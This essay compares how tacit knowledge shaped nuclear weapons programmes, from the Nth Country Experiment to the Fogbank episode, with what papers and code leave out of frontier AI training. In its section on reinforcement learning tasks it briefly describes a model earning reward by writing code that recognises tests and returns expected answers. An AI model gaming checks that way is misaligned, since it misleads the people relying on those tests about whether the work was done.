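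The public news of Hiroshima may have helped other countries build a bomb more than any stolen paper did. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, testified in 1945 that the big secret was that the bomb had gone off. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) cites this testimony to argue that every later bomb programme has begun knowing that a bomb could work. Britain's first test, in 1952, had a similar effect in France, where many people had thought that only a superpower could build a bomb. The French government committed to building one two years after the test.

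### When stolen plans slowed the work

Pakistan reportedly received far better documents than the Soviets had. American officials said China had given it the detailed design of a bomb that had already worked in a Chinese test. Even so, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, Pakistan needed several years to master one of the main parts. One official remarked that a cookbook doesn't mean "you can make a cake on the first try." Dennis, a historian of science writing in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, accepts the reports with some caution in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), but thinks the design did little to speed up Pakistan's bomb.

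Other documents probably slowed their recipients down. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole plans for uranium-enrichment machines from Urenco, a European nuclear fuel company. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* reports that Urenco had already given up on that design, and that the plans were incomplete and partly wrong. The plans also didn't explain the designers' choices, such as why they preferred one material to another. Pakistan dropped its own simpler design in favour of Khan's, and had to change its other enrichment plans to match. Montgomery cites an estimate by the physicist Scott Kemp that the resulting machine took six years to complete. Countries that developed a simple machine themselves needed two years on average.

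This comparison also counts against the importance of tacit knowledge, because those countries managed without anyone else's. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues from the experience of some twenty countries that nearly any state could now build a basic enrichment machine without foreign help. A competent team can apparently do better with a simple design it understands than with an advanced one it doesn't. Montgomery calls the ability to use outside technology "absorption capacity", and counts money, freedom to experiment and a mature organisation as part of it. Khan later sold his technology to Iran and Libya and complained that neither had the trained people or the know-how to use it.

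Iran got its machines to work, but it first lost a number of them because its technicians did not know one simple habit for handling the parts. Engineers took some time to trace the damage to this, and Carrigan thinks the problem probably delayed Iran by weeks. Once they had found the habit, it took only a few words to describe, so it was relational knowledge of the sort a visitor picks up in an afternoon.

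### Reasons to think design was the easier part

The record of first tests counts against giving tacit knowledge too large a role. Livermore failed at first, but the first tests of foreign programmes all seem to have worked in MacKenzie and Spinardi's survey, which ends before North Korea's first test in 2006. They acknowledge that these successes are a problem for anyone who thinks the knowledge cannot leave the place where people acquired it. One explanation is that each country relearned the skills before its test and took great care over it because the nuclear material had cost so much. If so, the lack of tacit knowledge would have added years of work without causing a first test to fail.

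But those years are hard to interpret, because every country had to make nuclear material as well as design a weapon. Making the material was usually the larger job. The workforce that built the American plutonium reactors reached 45,000, about 15 times the technical staff of Los Alamos. Only Livermore could draw on an existing supply of material. MacKenzie and Spinardi say they cannot tell how long the design alone would have taken anyone else. Unequal computing power complicates comparisons between AI companies in the same way.

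Hydrogen bombs are a further problem for the argument. The United States took seven years to go from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test. The Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three, though France took eight. The later countries knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, whereas early American designers had serious doubts. Designers also told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they trusted explicit knowledge more for the extra stage of a hydrogen bomb than for the atomic bomb that sets it off. Each country also had a working weapons organisation by then, so some of the speed may have come from its own experience.

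Even a country with no bomb veterans may have had scientists who spent years learning related skills in person, so it can wrongly appear to have worked from documents alone. Carrigan found that successful programmes almost never recruited foreigners for important work. They sent their own scientists to foreign laboratories, often under civilian energy programmes, and then brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one later ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Board. The training was mostly in peaceful uses of nuclear technology, but skills in handling nuclear materials carry over to weapons work.

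All these governments may also have made the job harder than necessary, because they wanted a first bomb that would lead to a modern arsenal. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued that a small group with the nuclear material could make a crude weapon using ordinary equipment. He later signed a more cautious analysis that put more weight on hands-on experience. As far as anyone knows, nobody has tried it, so MacKenzie and Spinardi do not rule it out.

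### Three physicists and a library

One experiment tested explicit knowledge alone. In 1964 Livermore hired two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb from public sources. They had just finished their doctorates and never worked on weapons. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The managers called it the Nth Country Experiment because they wanted to know how easily another country could get the bomb. They isolated the three men from the rest of the laboratory and dealt with them only in writing. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified records, the managers feared that a colleague's raised eyebrows might give something away.

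The team spent three person-years, over three calendar years, producing a design that it considered credible without a test. Livermore then sent Dobson and Selden to give briefings around the government. At the end of the tour, James Frank, a weapons designer who had edited the report on the experiment, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

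Censors have removed almost all the technical content from the published records. In *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein noted that Livermore's own reviewers thought the team's confidence in its predicted yield was unwarranted. He saw no good evidence that the design would have worked as intended, and he guessed that the explosion would have been much smaller than the team expected. Records released since then make the sceptical view less likely. Frank described the experiment as a success in briefings to officials, and the State Department called the design workable in a notice. But most of the people who called the experiment a success had run it, and nobody built the bomb.

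Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes from the experiment that the limiting factor was nuclear material, not scientific know-how. That is fair for a design on paper, but the three men had advantages that a small country might not. When they described a test they wanted to run, experienced Livermore designers calculated the result for them. They could also use the laboratory's computers. When an official asked whether any three physicists could have done as well, Frank suggested that they could not, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

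The experiment also left out production, because the team assumed that its imaginary country had factories and workshops. One appendix to the report estimated that the plants to make the nuclear material would cost $60 million, with several hundred staff and running costs of about $10 million a year. Frank told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that passing on understanding was much more difficult. The experiment is good evidence that talented newcomers could work out a plausible design from published physics. It could not test the work of turning such a design into an object, which was the main reason Los Alamos had needed thousands of people.

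### Slower and more expensive

Most of these cases fit Dennis's conclusion that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop. He calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. The delay gives governments that want to prevent the spread of weapons time for diplomacy and economic pressure.

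Bomb programmes did not get faster as more information became public. The political scientist Jacques Hymans (2012) counted seven countries that launched dedicated bomb projects before 1970, and all seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded, and they took about 17 years. If newcomers had mainly lacked published physics and engineering, the later projects should have been quicker. But the later countries also differed from the early ones in other ways. Montgomery lists weak motivation, poor government, export controls and sabotage among the obstacles programmes can face. Hymans's figures are therefore better evidence that public documents were not enough than that tacit knowledge was the missing part.

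A programme that is delayed long enough may never finish, because a war, a change of government or a deal with other countries can end it first. How much a delay matters depends on what the leading country does with the time and how long the follower's backers are willing to keep paying.

### Skills built into equipment

The delay can shrink as people find ways of doing without the skill. Dennis gives the example of the cyclotron, a particle accelerator that Ernest Lawrence invented at Berkeley. Lawrence's group published many papers about it, but in the early years other laboratories often could not build one without help from one of his students. Even Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his would work. Today manufacturers can buy a particle accelerator.

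Biologists went through the same change with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get the reaction to work. Now laboratories buy a machine that staff need only learn to operate. Sociologists call building a skill into a tool in this way black-boxing. The firms that make the machines still need the skill, but the laboratories don't. For this reason Dennis argues that what counts as tacit knowledge changes over time, and a list of hard-to-copy skills from one decade can be badly out of date in the next.

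Black-boxing has made parts of bomb design easier too. Computers took over the arithmetic that the women at Los Alamos had done by hand. By the mid-1990s anyone could buy a computer as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s, and companies sold software derived from the laboratories' programs. But designers who had the best such programs told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they still depended on judgement built up over years of testing.

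MacKenzie and Spinardi treat Iraq as the best test of how far bought equipment can replace skilled people, because international inspectors examined its programme closely after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had plenty of money, a fairly large number of trained scientists and ample computing power. Its team searched the published literature thoroughly and obtained relevant software. Companies from at least seven countries, including Germany, the United States and Japan, sold it specialised equipment, but after about 15 years Iraq still had no bomb.

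Other causes also slowed Iraq's programme. In 1981 Israel bombed the reactor from which Iraq may have planned to get its plutonium, which pushed the programme towards a more difficult source of nuclear material. Foreign governments also intercepted some of the equipment. The design work is better evidence because it did not depend on the reactor. Iraqi designers produced at least five versions, and an American weapons designer judged each to be better than the last but all of them primitive. By 1991 the Iraqi designers had not settled on a final version. According to one assessment, a shortage of skilled staff had held back both the design and the production of nuclear material. Iraq was apparently learning slowly and had to develop for itself much of what it could not buy.

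Khan reportedly offered Libya all the equipment for making nuclear weapons in one package. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have operated it. He thinks that even if the whole package had arrived, Libya would have depended on its supplier for every skill needed to assemble a weapon.

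## Can a team lose knowledge that it still has on paper?

Countries that copied the American bomb had to learn skills that their documents left out. American weapons designers feared that the United States could lose these skills too, even though it had its files, laboratories and many of the people who had done the work. After the country stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, outsiders could begin to see whether the designers were right.

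### What the designers could not write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi did most of their interviews with American weapons staff between 1989 and 1991. By then, designing a warhead had become routine enough that some found it dull. Designers simulated explosions with computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines. If code can ever capture all of a team's know-how, it should have done so here, after four decades of generous funding and with some of the fastest computers in the world.

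Nuclear weapons designers did not think their computer programs fully captured the physics of an explosion. One said that you "can't even write down all the relevant equations, much less solve them." Another thought the programs explained 95% of the physics at best, and sometimes only half. Designers considered a prediction pretty good if the explosion's yield came within 25% of it. The laboratories adjusted their programs to fit past tests, and would not use a new one until it reproduced the old results. But a test measures the combined effect of many processes that happen almost at once, so several different programs can match the same test. Any of them may be badly wrong about the next weapon, and the designers could not tell in advance where the errors would be.

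The designers relied on what they called judgement, a feel for what would work and for which parts of a program to trust. They developed it over years by comparing predictions with tests and working beside more experienced designers. A newcomer with a background in the relevant physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the country in the late 1980s, and another about seventy. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook but gave up because the knowledge was "too dynamic."

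Some of this judgement belonged to the group. Younger designers checked their simulations and test results with senior colleagues, and no design went into production without intensive review. A Livermore designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a full test, and described men in tears over how colleagues had received their ideas.

The factories depended on judgement too. Documents had never been exact enough to guarantee an identical weapon, so production workers learned to make up for what the documents left out. Because a drawing cannot list every harmless imperfection, a designer had to decide whether a small scratch on a part mattered. Livermore handled 150 to 200 requests for such decisions a month for each type of weapon.

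### Whether to believe them

These witnesses had something to gain. The laboratories were fighting a proposed ban on nuclear testing, and one of their main arguments was that nobody could maintain weapons without tests. The designers were also describing their own skill as rare and irreplaceable.

MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that people with other interests told them the same thing. The minority of staff who favoured a test ban did not deny the role of judgement. Neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, and some of them gave good reasons for thinking the programs inadequate. This is a reasonable answer, although all these people had learned their views in the same few institutions. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that nearly all their interviewees had worked on small, highly refined weapons with little margin for error.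 A cruder design tolerates more error, so it probably needs less judgement.

### Uninventing the bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if nobody designed or built a nuclear weapon for long enough, say two generations, the tacit skills could die out even though the drawings and data would survive. People could make weapons again afterwards, but they would have to reinvent much of the work, even with detailed records of how it was done before. This argument challenged the view, held by many defence experts, that the bomb could not be uninvented.

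Nuclear weapons could still be rebuilt after being "uninvented." The people rebuilding them would have the same advantages as the countries that followed the United States, including the knowledge that a bomb can work. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction that would slow the rebuilding, perhaps enough for other countries to notice.

They also thought a country might uninvent its weapons by accident. As warheads age, staff must keep deciding whether a changed or replaced part matters, and each year fewer of them would have seen a full test.

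The designers worried most that their successors would not notice what they had lost. The laboratories had already voluntarily paused testing for three years from 1958. One veteran recalled that "you start to believe your calculations," and that young staff really believed them once the older ones had left. When testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how ageing affected their weapons. In 1993 Los Alamos gathered 22 of its leading current and retired staff to discuss its future. One predicted "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons," especially their own designs.

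### Life after testing

Within a decade, the laboratories stopped saying they needed nuclear tests. Gusterson describes the change in *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* (Institute for Advanced Study). At a two-day meeting in May 1993, the laboratory directors tried to persuade the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, to allow more tests. The meeting went badly for them, and on the second afternoon one director offered to keep the weapons reliable without testing if the laboratories kept the same resources. The government accepted. The replacement programme, stockpile stewardship, began at $4.5 billion a year and grew to over $8 billion by the time Gusterson wrote. It paid for supercomputers, a giant laser and other machines for studying parts of an explosion.

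The reversal makes the earlier testimony look partly like bargaining. But the designers may still have been right about judgement, because the money bought new ways to acquire it. According to Gusterson, Livermore found new forms of apprenticeship, and its managers said that experiments and simulations now built and tested expert judgement as explosions once had.

Researchers who worked inside the laboratories also found more continuity than MacKenzie and Spinardi had expected. McNamara's *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006) draws on six years she spent as an anthropologist at Los Alamos, starting in 1997. She found plenty of anxiety there. Engineers joked that they were dinosaurs, and one, who kept souvenirs from twenty years of nuclear tests, doubted that younger colleagues could carry out a test if asked. He wanted to know how to "save a dying culture". Yet nearly fifteen years after the last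 test, she judged the weapons programmes "remarkably healthy", even though many of the most experienced people had left. She attributed this to a community that kept its shared purpose and continued to turn newcomers into members.

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, responded to MacKenzie and Spinardi in 2007, arguing that weapons knowledge is spread over many specialties and that teams also need skill in working across them. He added that after testing stopped, practice had changed as well as decayed. If he is right, counting veteran designers exaggerates the loss in one way, since they never held most of the knowledge. But it may also miss a loss, because a laboratory could keep an expert in every specialty and still lose the ability to combine their work.

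Both replies came from people who worked for the weapons laboratories, and McNamara's evidence concerns confidence more than ability. She notes that nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the deterrent, but one would expect that whether the skills had survived or their loss was hard to see. A retired designer gave Gusterson a pessimistic view in 1995, comparing an inexperienced designer using a simulation program to a drunk driver who is sure of his own judgement.

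There is some evidence that the worry was justified. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the refurbishment of an ageing Air Force bomb. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American warheads, had assumed that computer modelling would get a component's design right and that a physical test would then succeed, so its schedule left no time for a failure. Some of the tests failed, and reviewers from the Air Force and Livermore advised delaying production to do more. The NNSA began production anyway and ran further tests later. The auditors blamed the rushed schedule rather than inexperienced designers, but the result was much the same, because the agency relied on a prediction instead of a check.

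The giant laser also produced less energy than the simulations predicted, and it missed its 2012 target for ignition, the point at which fusion releases more energy than the laser delivers. It reached ignition in December 2022. The simulations were wrong about something new, but people who could keep experimenting corrected them.

### A material called Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material used in some American warheads. A plant at Y-12, a government site in Tennessee, made it in the 1980s. Production stopped, the plant closed in the 1990s, and the government dismantled all of it except a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration began a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines, and needed to make Fogbank again.

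The agency had made Fogbank before, but GAO found that it had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone with expertise in it had retired or left. The agency knew this was one of the programme's greatest risks. In 2000 it considered an easier substitute but rejected it, partly because the Navy preferred a material with a proven test record and partly because the agency was confident that it could make Fogbank again. The agency's own review of an earlier refurbishment warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often a false assumption.

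Staff pieced the process together from historical records, according to a 2009 Los Alamos journal article quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. In March 2007 they found problems in the final batches. The NNSA declared a "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for the laboratories and factories, but still missed its deadline that September. The first refurbished warhead came a year late. GAO put the cost at $69 million, with $22 million spent on fixing production, $23 million on developing a substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby.

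*Curating the Stockpile*, a post by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that monitors the laboratories, sums up the explanation in the Los Alamos article "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained" as "It's the impurity, stupid!" According to the popular history site Historic Mysteries, the new production line cleaned its ingredients with processes that had not existed when the original team worked. This removed a substance that had produced an impurity the finished material needed, which the original makers had not known mattered.

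Collins would call this unrecognised knowledge, like that of Stradivari's varnish. The Fogbank makers could not have recorded the impurity's role because nobody knew it had one, and a retired worker might not have been able to explain it either. The impurity came from the old ingredients and remained after the old cleaning process. When the new team improved the cleaning, it removed the impurity.

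Better archives would have helped with other gaps. Rocky Flats, the Colorado factory that made most of the plutonium cores in the American stockpile, left far more records when it stopped work in 1989. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of its notebooks, welding procedures and drawings in a vault in Denver. Someone remaking a Rocky Flats part can look up how the welders worked. But people write down what they think is worth noting, so an impurity that nobody suspects can easily go unmentioned.

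The NNSA denied that it had ever lost the recipe for Fogbank. In an August 2009 list of questions and answers, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency said it had faced the usual difficulties of starting up a complex production line, made worse by the retirement of experienced staff. It said the new Fogbank was as good as the original or better. The Center, an advocacy group, also objected to press coverage that blamed the delay on lost expertise, and read the audit as evidence of terrible management.

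The agency's denial is hard to reconcile with the impurity, since a recipe that gives the wrong result is missing something. The criticism of management is fair, but much of the mismanagement was allowing too little time to relearn the process. The loss was also not permanent. The failure led the new makers to understand an accidental feature of the old plant and why the material works, which Historic Mysteries says lets them control its quality better than the original team could.

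### Keeping a skill in use

The NNSA had a plan for relearning how to make Fogbank, and the reasons it went wrong show how expensive it is to maintain a skill. Engineers were supposed to practise in the pilot plant while a new factory was built. They did so from 2000 to 2003, until the agency moved the money to projects it considered more urgent. GAO reports that when the agency paid for more work from 2004, the engineers learned that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product. They were learning things through practice that they had not learned from the records, but they got less practice than planned.

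The new factory was meant to open in March 2005, which would have left two years to perfect the process, but it opened about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing building at Y-12 in thirty years, and the site had little recent experience of managing such a project. Its staff had to relearn how to open a factory before they could relearn how to make Fogbank. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff and to calibrate the instruments, and it disagreed with the agency about which safety rules applied.

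At the assembly plant, by contrast, the government paid to prevent this kind of loss. Part of the $24 million for standby went to maintaining the skills of technicians who had no refurbished warheads to assemble. In a budget, this looks like money spent on producing nothing, so it is easy to cut, and the harm may not appear until someone needs the skill again.

Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer who supported a test ban, proposed a cheaper way to preserve old weapons. According to Gusterson, he wanted to replace ageing warheads with identical copies of designs that had already passed their tests, whereas the laboratories chose to let the weapons change under expert supervision. Kidder's plan would require less judgement about new designs, but the Fogbank case shows that making an identical copy also takes judgement, because suppliers, equipment and safety rules change and someone has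 to work out which changes matter.

Frontier AI labs train new models constantly, so their engineers get the practice that weapons designers lost, at least while people still do the work themselves. They would probably notice a problem like Fogbank's in weeks rather than decades. But the labs also replace their chips, software and data much faster than Y-12 replaced its plant, and people often move between companies. A method may work partly because of some feature of the old system that nobody noticed, and the next system may not have it. The lab that invented the method can go back and compare the two systems, which a follower with only the written recipe cannot do.

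## Which parts of training a frontier model are missing from papers and code?

Anyone training a large AI model today has far more published material to start from than the bomb builders had. Some developers give away their weights, a few also release their data and code, and free manuals explain how to run hundreds of chips together. This material covers some stages of the work better than others. Some of what is missing is secret and some seems to be tacit, and the table is a rough attempt to separate the two. It is based on public accounts, so it probably misses secrets unknown outside the labs.

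| Stage | Often published | Mostly secret | Seems tacit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing data | Amount of data, general filtering methods | Sources, mixture, purchased material | Judging which data is worth keeping |
| Small test runs | How to extrapolate from small models | Most results, especially failures | Knowing which gains will last at full size |
| Setting up the large run | Final settings of open models | Settings of closed models | Deciding when the run is ready |
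| Keeping the run alive | Failure counts, recovery methods | Monitoring tools, local fixes | Telling a harmless wobble from a fault |
| Reinforcement learning tasks | General methods, some open tasks | The best tasks and expert answers | Spotting tasks that reward the wrong thing |
| Judging results | Benchmark scores | Private tests | Weighing tests that disagree |

### What developers disclose

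Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the official documents for 41 releases, each a downloadable model or group of models, against 24 requirements about pretraining, such as describing how the developer obtained its data or how much computing the final run used. The 27 releases whose developers had published the weights but little about how they made them met 5.2 requirements on average. The other 14 came with substantial access to code and data and met 16.1 on average, though the comparison is partly circular because the releases were grouped by that access. No release met all 24 requirements. Partial answers scored nothing.

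Developers don't reliably publish more about their newer models. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases, and the disclosure score fell in 11 and rose in six. DeepSeek's fell from 6 to 3. Meta listed the data sources for its first Llama model and the share drawn from each, but gave no equivalent list for later Llama models. The later mixtures were secret rather than tacit, because Meta had already shown that it could write such a list.

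A few groups publish nearly everything. *Puro-2B* (2026), which describes training a small model for about $5,000, calls such releases "open-recipe" to distinguish them from releases of weights alone. The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), come with data, code, training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A newcomer can follow one of these runs from beginning to end, though many small groups could not afford to repeat it.

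OpenAI published much less about GPT-4.5, its largest model when it came out in February 2025. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) says that the company scaled up pretraining and used "new supervision techniques", but does not describe them. That April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the project on video with three people who had worked on it. They said little about the recipe but a good deal about what the work had been like. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on the video, includes many of their remarks.

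### Choosing the data

Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 came with a statement of how much data the developers had used. Only five came with an adequate account of how they had obtained it, and none with an adequate breakdown by subject.

A lab could disclose its list of data sources, but it is harder to write down how to choose well from them. Two teams that both name Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, may have kept very different pages from it. Islam and Zaman cite experiments in which the age, mixture and filtering of the data changed how well a model performed, and these effects sometimes persisted after later training. The finished filters are code, and the developers of all 14 of the more open releases documented theirs adequately. But a reader who has the filters still doesn't know which others the team tried and rejected, or what made the team suspicious of a batch of text.

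Nathan Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, an open Ai2 project that trained existing models further, thinks data work is often the most useful and least glamorous part of model building. In Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, he says the two main bottlenecks in such projects are computing power and, after that, a shortage of people willing to keep grinding through data experiments. That sounds more like a shortage of patience than of rare skill. But data may matter more at the frontier, since OpenAI's team told Altman that computing power no longer limited the best models they could produce.

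### Which small experiments to trust

Engineers use small test runs to predict which changes will still help at full size. They train the same design at several sizes and plot the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, against the amount of computation used. If the points lie on a smooth curve, they extend it to a size they have not tried.

Suppose one change saves 4% of the computing needed to train a small model, but the saving halves each time the model grows tenfold. Another change saves only 1%, but its saving doubles with each tenfold increase. At a thousand times the size, the first saves 0.5% and the second saves 8%, so a team that tested only the smallest size would pick the wrong change. Testing larger models would show which is better, but if each test takes ten times as much computing as the one before, the team has to stop somewhere and estimate the savings at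 larger sizes.

OpenAI began preparing for GPT-4.5 about a year before the run started. The team did several very large test runs, which it called de-risking runs, and added features in a careful order to check that each gain lasted as the model grew. Parts of the design still scaled in ways that surprised them. OpenAI had more experience with large runs than almost anyone, so a lab trying to copy its work after a few small experiments should expect more surprises.

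The method of extrapolating is public, but teams rarely publish the experiments that failed. In his CERN lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Tunstall says that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. He works for Hugging Face, a company that publishes its recipes, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation. Some of this missing knowledge is what Collins called relational knowledge. Hugging Face tried to supply it in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes the problems and dead ends as well as the final choices.

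Engineers also speak of "yolo runs" (from "you only live once"), in which a team launches a large run with several changes it has not tested separately. Lambert calls managing these runs well a coveted skill, and one that seems very hard to write down, because the team is relying on changes it has no results for.

Some stages need much less of this judgement. The Tülu 3 team ran about 80% of its experiments on a model with eight billion parameters, about 19% on one with 70 billion, and only a handful on the largest, with 405 billion. Lambert reports that results in this kind of training now carry over to larger models extremely well. For such work, a follower with a modest budget can check most of a published recipe for itself.

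### Moving to a bigger machine

A design that works on a few hundred GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, can behave differently on many thousands. Public manuals only cover systems much smaller than the largest ones. Hugging Face's "Ultra-Scale Playbook" is about 30,000 words long and draws on more than 4,000 experiments, but the largest experiment used 512 GPUs, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*.

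*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes problems that arose at a fairly modest scale in training Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters. Measured training speed fell by 22% when the developers went from 16 machines to 60, and they needed several rounds of tuning to recover it. Training also became unstable when they fed the model too much text at each step. A mismatch between number formats in one part of the model caused another slowdown, and fixing it made training 13.7% faster. Now that these problems have been found and published, other teams can look for them.

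GPT-4.5 needed more computing power than any single OpenAI cluster could supply, so the team had to train it across several. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said they could not have used exactly the same software as for GPT-4. They had to change how the system tracked the state of the run. OpenAI had all its own files on GPT-4, but these were not enough for a new design, just as Los Alamos's files were not enough for one at Livermore.

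Someone also has to decide when a run is ready to launch. The team told Altman that it almost always launches with "a lot of unresolved issues". Waiting would give engineers time to fix some of them but leave an expensive machine idle, and engineers discover many faults in new hardware only by using it. Failure rates were high early in the run and dropped a great deal as the team came to understand the equipment.

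### Keeping a run alive

Most large runs are synchronous, which means that if one GPU fails, the others stop. The job then restarts from the last checkpoint. When Meta pretrained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, it counted 419 unexpected failures in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. *MoFa* (2025) gives the average as one failure every three hours.

Later machines are several times larger. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimated that a job on that many GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. Recovery took up to ten minutes, which left eight of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%. The team, most of whom work at Meta, divided the machine into groups of thousands of GPUs, each training on its own share of the data. When a GPU fails, only its group stops. That group loads the latest checkpoint while the others finish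 a step, then adds an empty update when the groups exchange updates at the end of the step. After the exchange, it has the same model as the others. This cut the stall to three minutes and raised useful training time to 80%.

A rival can read how this works, and a strong engineering team could probably rebuild it, but checking it is expensive. Salpekar and colleagues wanted to repeat their timing measurements, because some steps vary a lot from one attempt to the next, but experiments at that scale cost too much. They also tested the effect on the model's quality with only 256 GPUs and extrapolated.

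In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while it was training Gemini. Salpekar and colleagues recorded 678 interruptions in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, 37 of them from numerical faults. Engineers traced the 37 to seven machines, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

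Meta's engineers responded by building a tool that detects intermittent faults by repeating identical training steps on a machine and comparing the results. This turns part of a difficult skill into a routine check. OpenAI has done something similar for networks. In May 2026 its engineers described a new protocol for handling congestion and failures, which lets researchers concentrate on the model instead of the network, according to StationLM's *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network* (2026). Courses now cover the subject openly too. Foreman's *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (2026), a course session run by Argonne National Laboratory, allowed about half an hour for starting a run and an hour for keeping it going.

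Tools have not removed the need for judgement. During the GPT-4.5 run, jobs crashed perhaps once in every hundred or every thousand steps. The team kept looking for the cause instead of simply restarting each time. They voted on the most likely explanation, and the correct one got the fewest votes. It was a bug in a summing function in PyTorch, the free software library that much of the field uses. OpenAI's run triggered a faulty part of the code that few other users reached. Fixing one line solved several problems that had seemed unrelated.

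The bug resembles the transformer in the TEA laser, a part that nobody thought important. Once found, the bug could be described in a sentence, and a fix in a shared library helps everyone. But a team that copied the fix would not have learned the habit of investigating a rare crash until someone could explain it. The Glasgow physicists learned a similar habit from their Russian visitor.

Engineers watching a run also have to decide when something is wrong. One OpenAI engineer compared interpreting the noisy signals to "reading tea leaves". Another said that about half the trends that looked really bad turned out to be fine. Stopping a run too often wastes money, but so does letting a faulty one continue for a week. Tunstall warns that a bug in how the software splits a model across chips can spoil a run for days without anyone noticing.

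Training logs supply only some of what papers and code leave out. In 2022 Meta published the logbook its engineers kept while training the model OPT-175B. When the loss shot up, they went back to an earlier checkpoint, reduced the learning rate (how far the model adjusts at each step) and carried on. A reader can learn that remedy from the logbook, but it is harder to learn when to leave a run alone, because engineers seldom record a decision to do nothing.

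### Writing tasks for reinforcement learning

Labs have put much more effort into reinforcement learning since 2024. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* reports that the compute used for this stage grew much faster than the compute used for pretraining. Islam and Zaman's count omits reinforcement learning, so there is no equally careful record of what developers disclose about it.

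A training task needs a problem, an environment for the model to work in, and a way to grade the result. Suppose the problem is a faulty program and the grader checks whether a set of tests passes. A model could earn the reward by repairing the program, but also by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Someone has to notice this and change the grader, and a new task may go wrong in a different way. Finished tasks are files, which a lab can keep secret or lose, but the ability to anticipate how a model will exploit a task seems to come from having watched many models do it.

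DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appears to think that this stage explains much of the gap with American labs. According to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, a partial translation of a leaked 2026 recording that Liang has not confirmed, he told investors that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. He said American companies had started earlier, that Chinese ones had been working on it seriously for only about half a year, and that more money would not speed it up. He expected Chinese companies to largely solve the problem within a year.

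If the transcript is accurate, it is good evidence that some of this work takes time even when everyone knows it is needed, but it doesn't show that the work is tacit. Earlier in the same meeting Liang said that DeepSeek could not afford high-quality labelling on the American scale, so the delay may be due to money instead. A company raising money also has reason to promise that a gap will close soon. Still, he had his most important researchers doing the labelling. A company usually hands a job to cheaper staff if it can write clear instructions for it, so this suggests that labelling may be hard to put into instructions.

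### Judging the result

Developers publish benchmark scores, but a score is hard to interpret if the training data included the test questions. None of the 41 releases in Islam and Zaman's study included enough information to rule this out. OpenAI's team avoided the problem by testing GPT-4.5 on the company's own code, which had never been on the internet. Any company with private code can copy this simple method.

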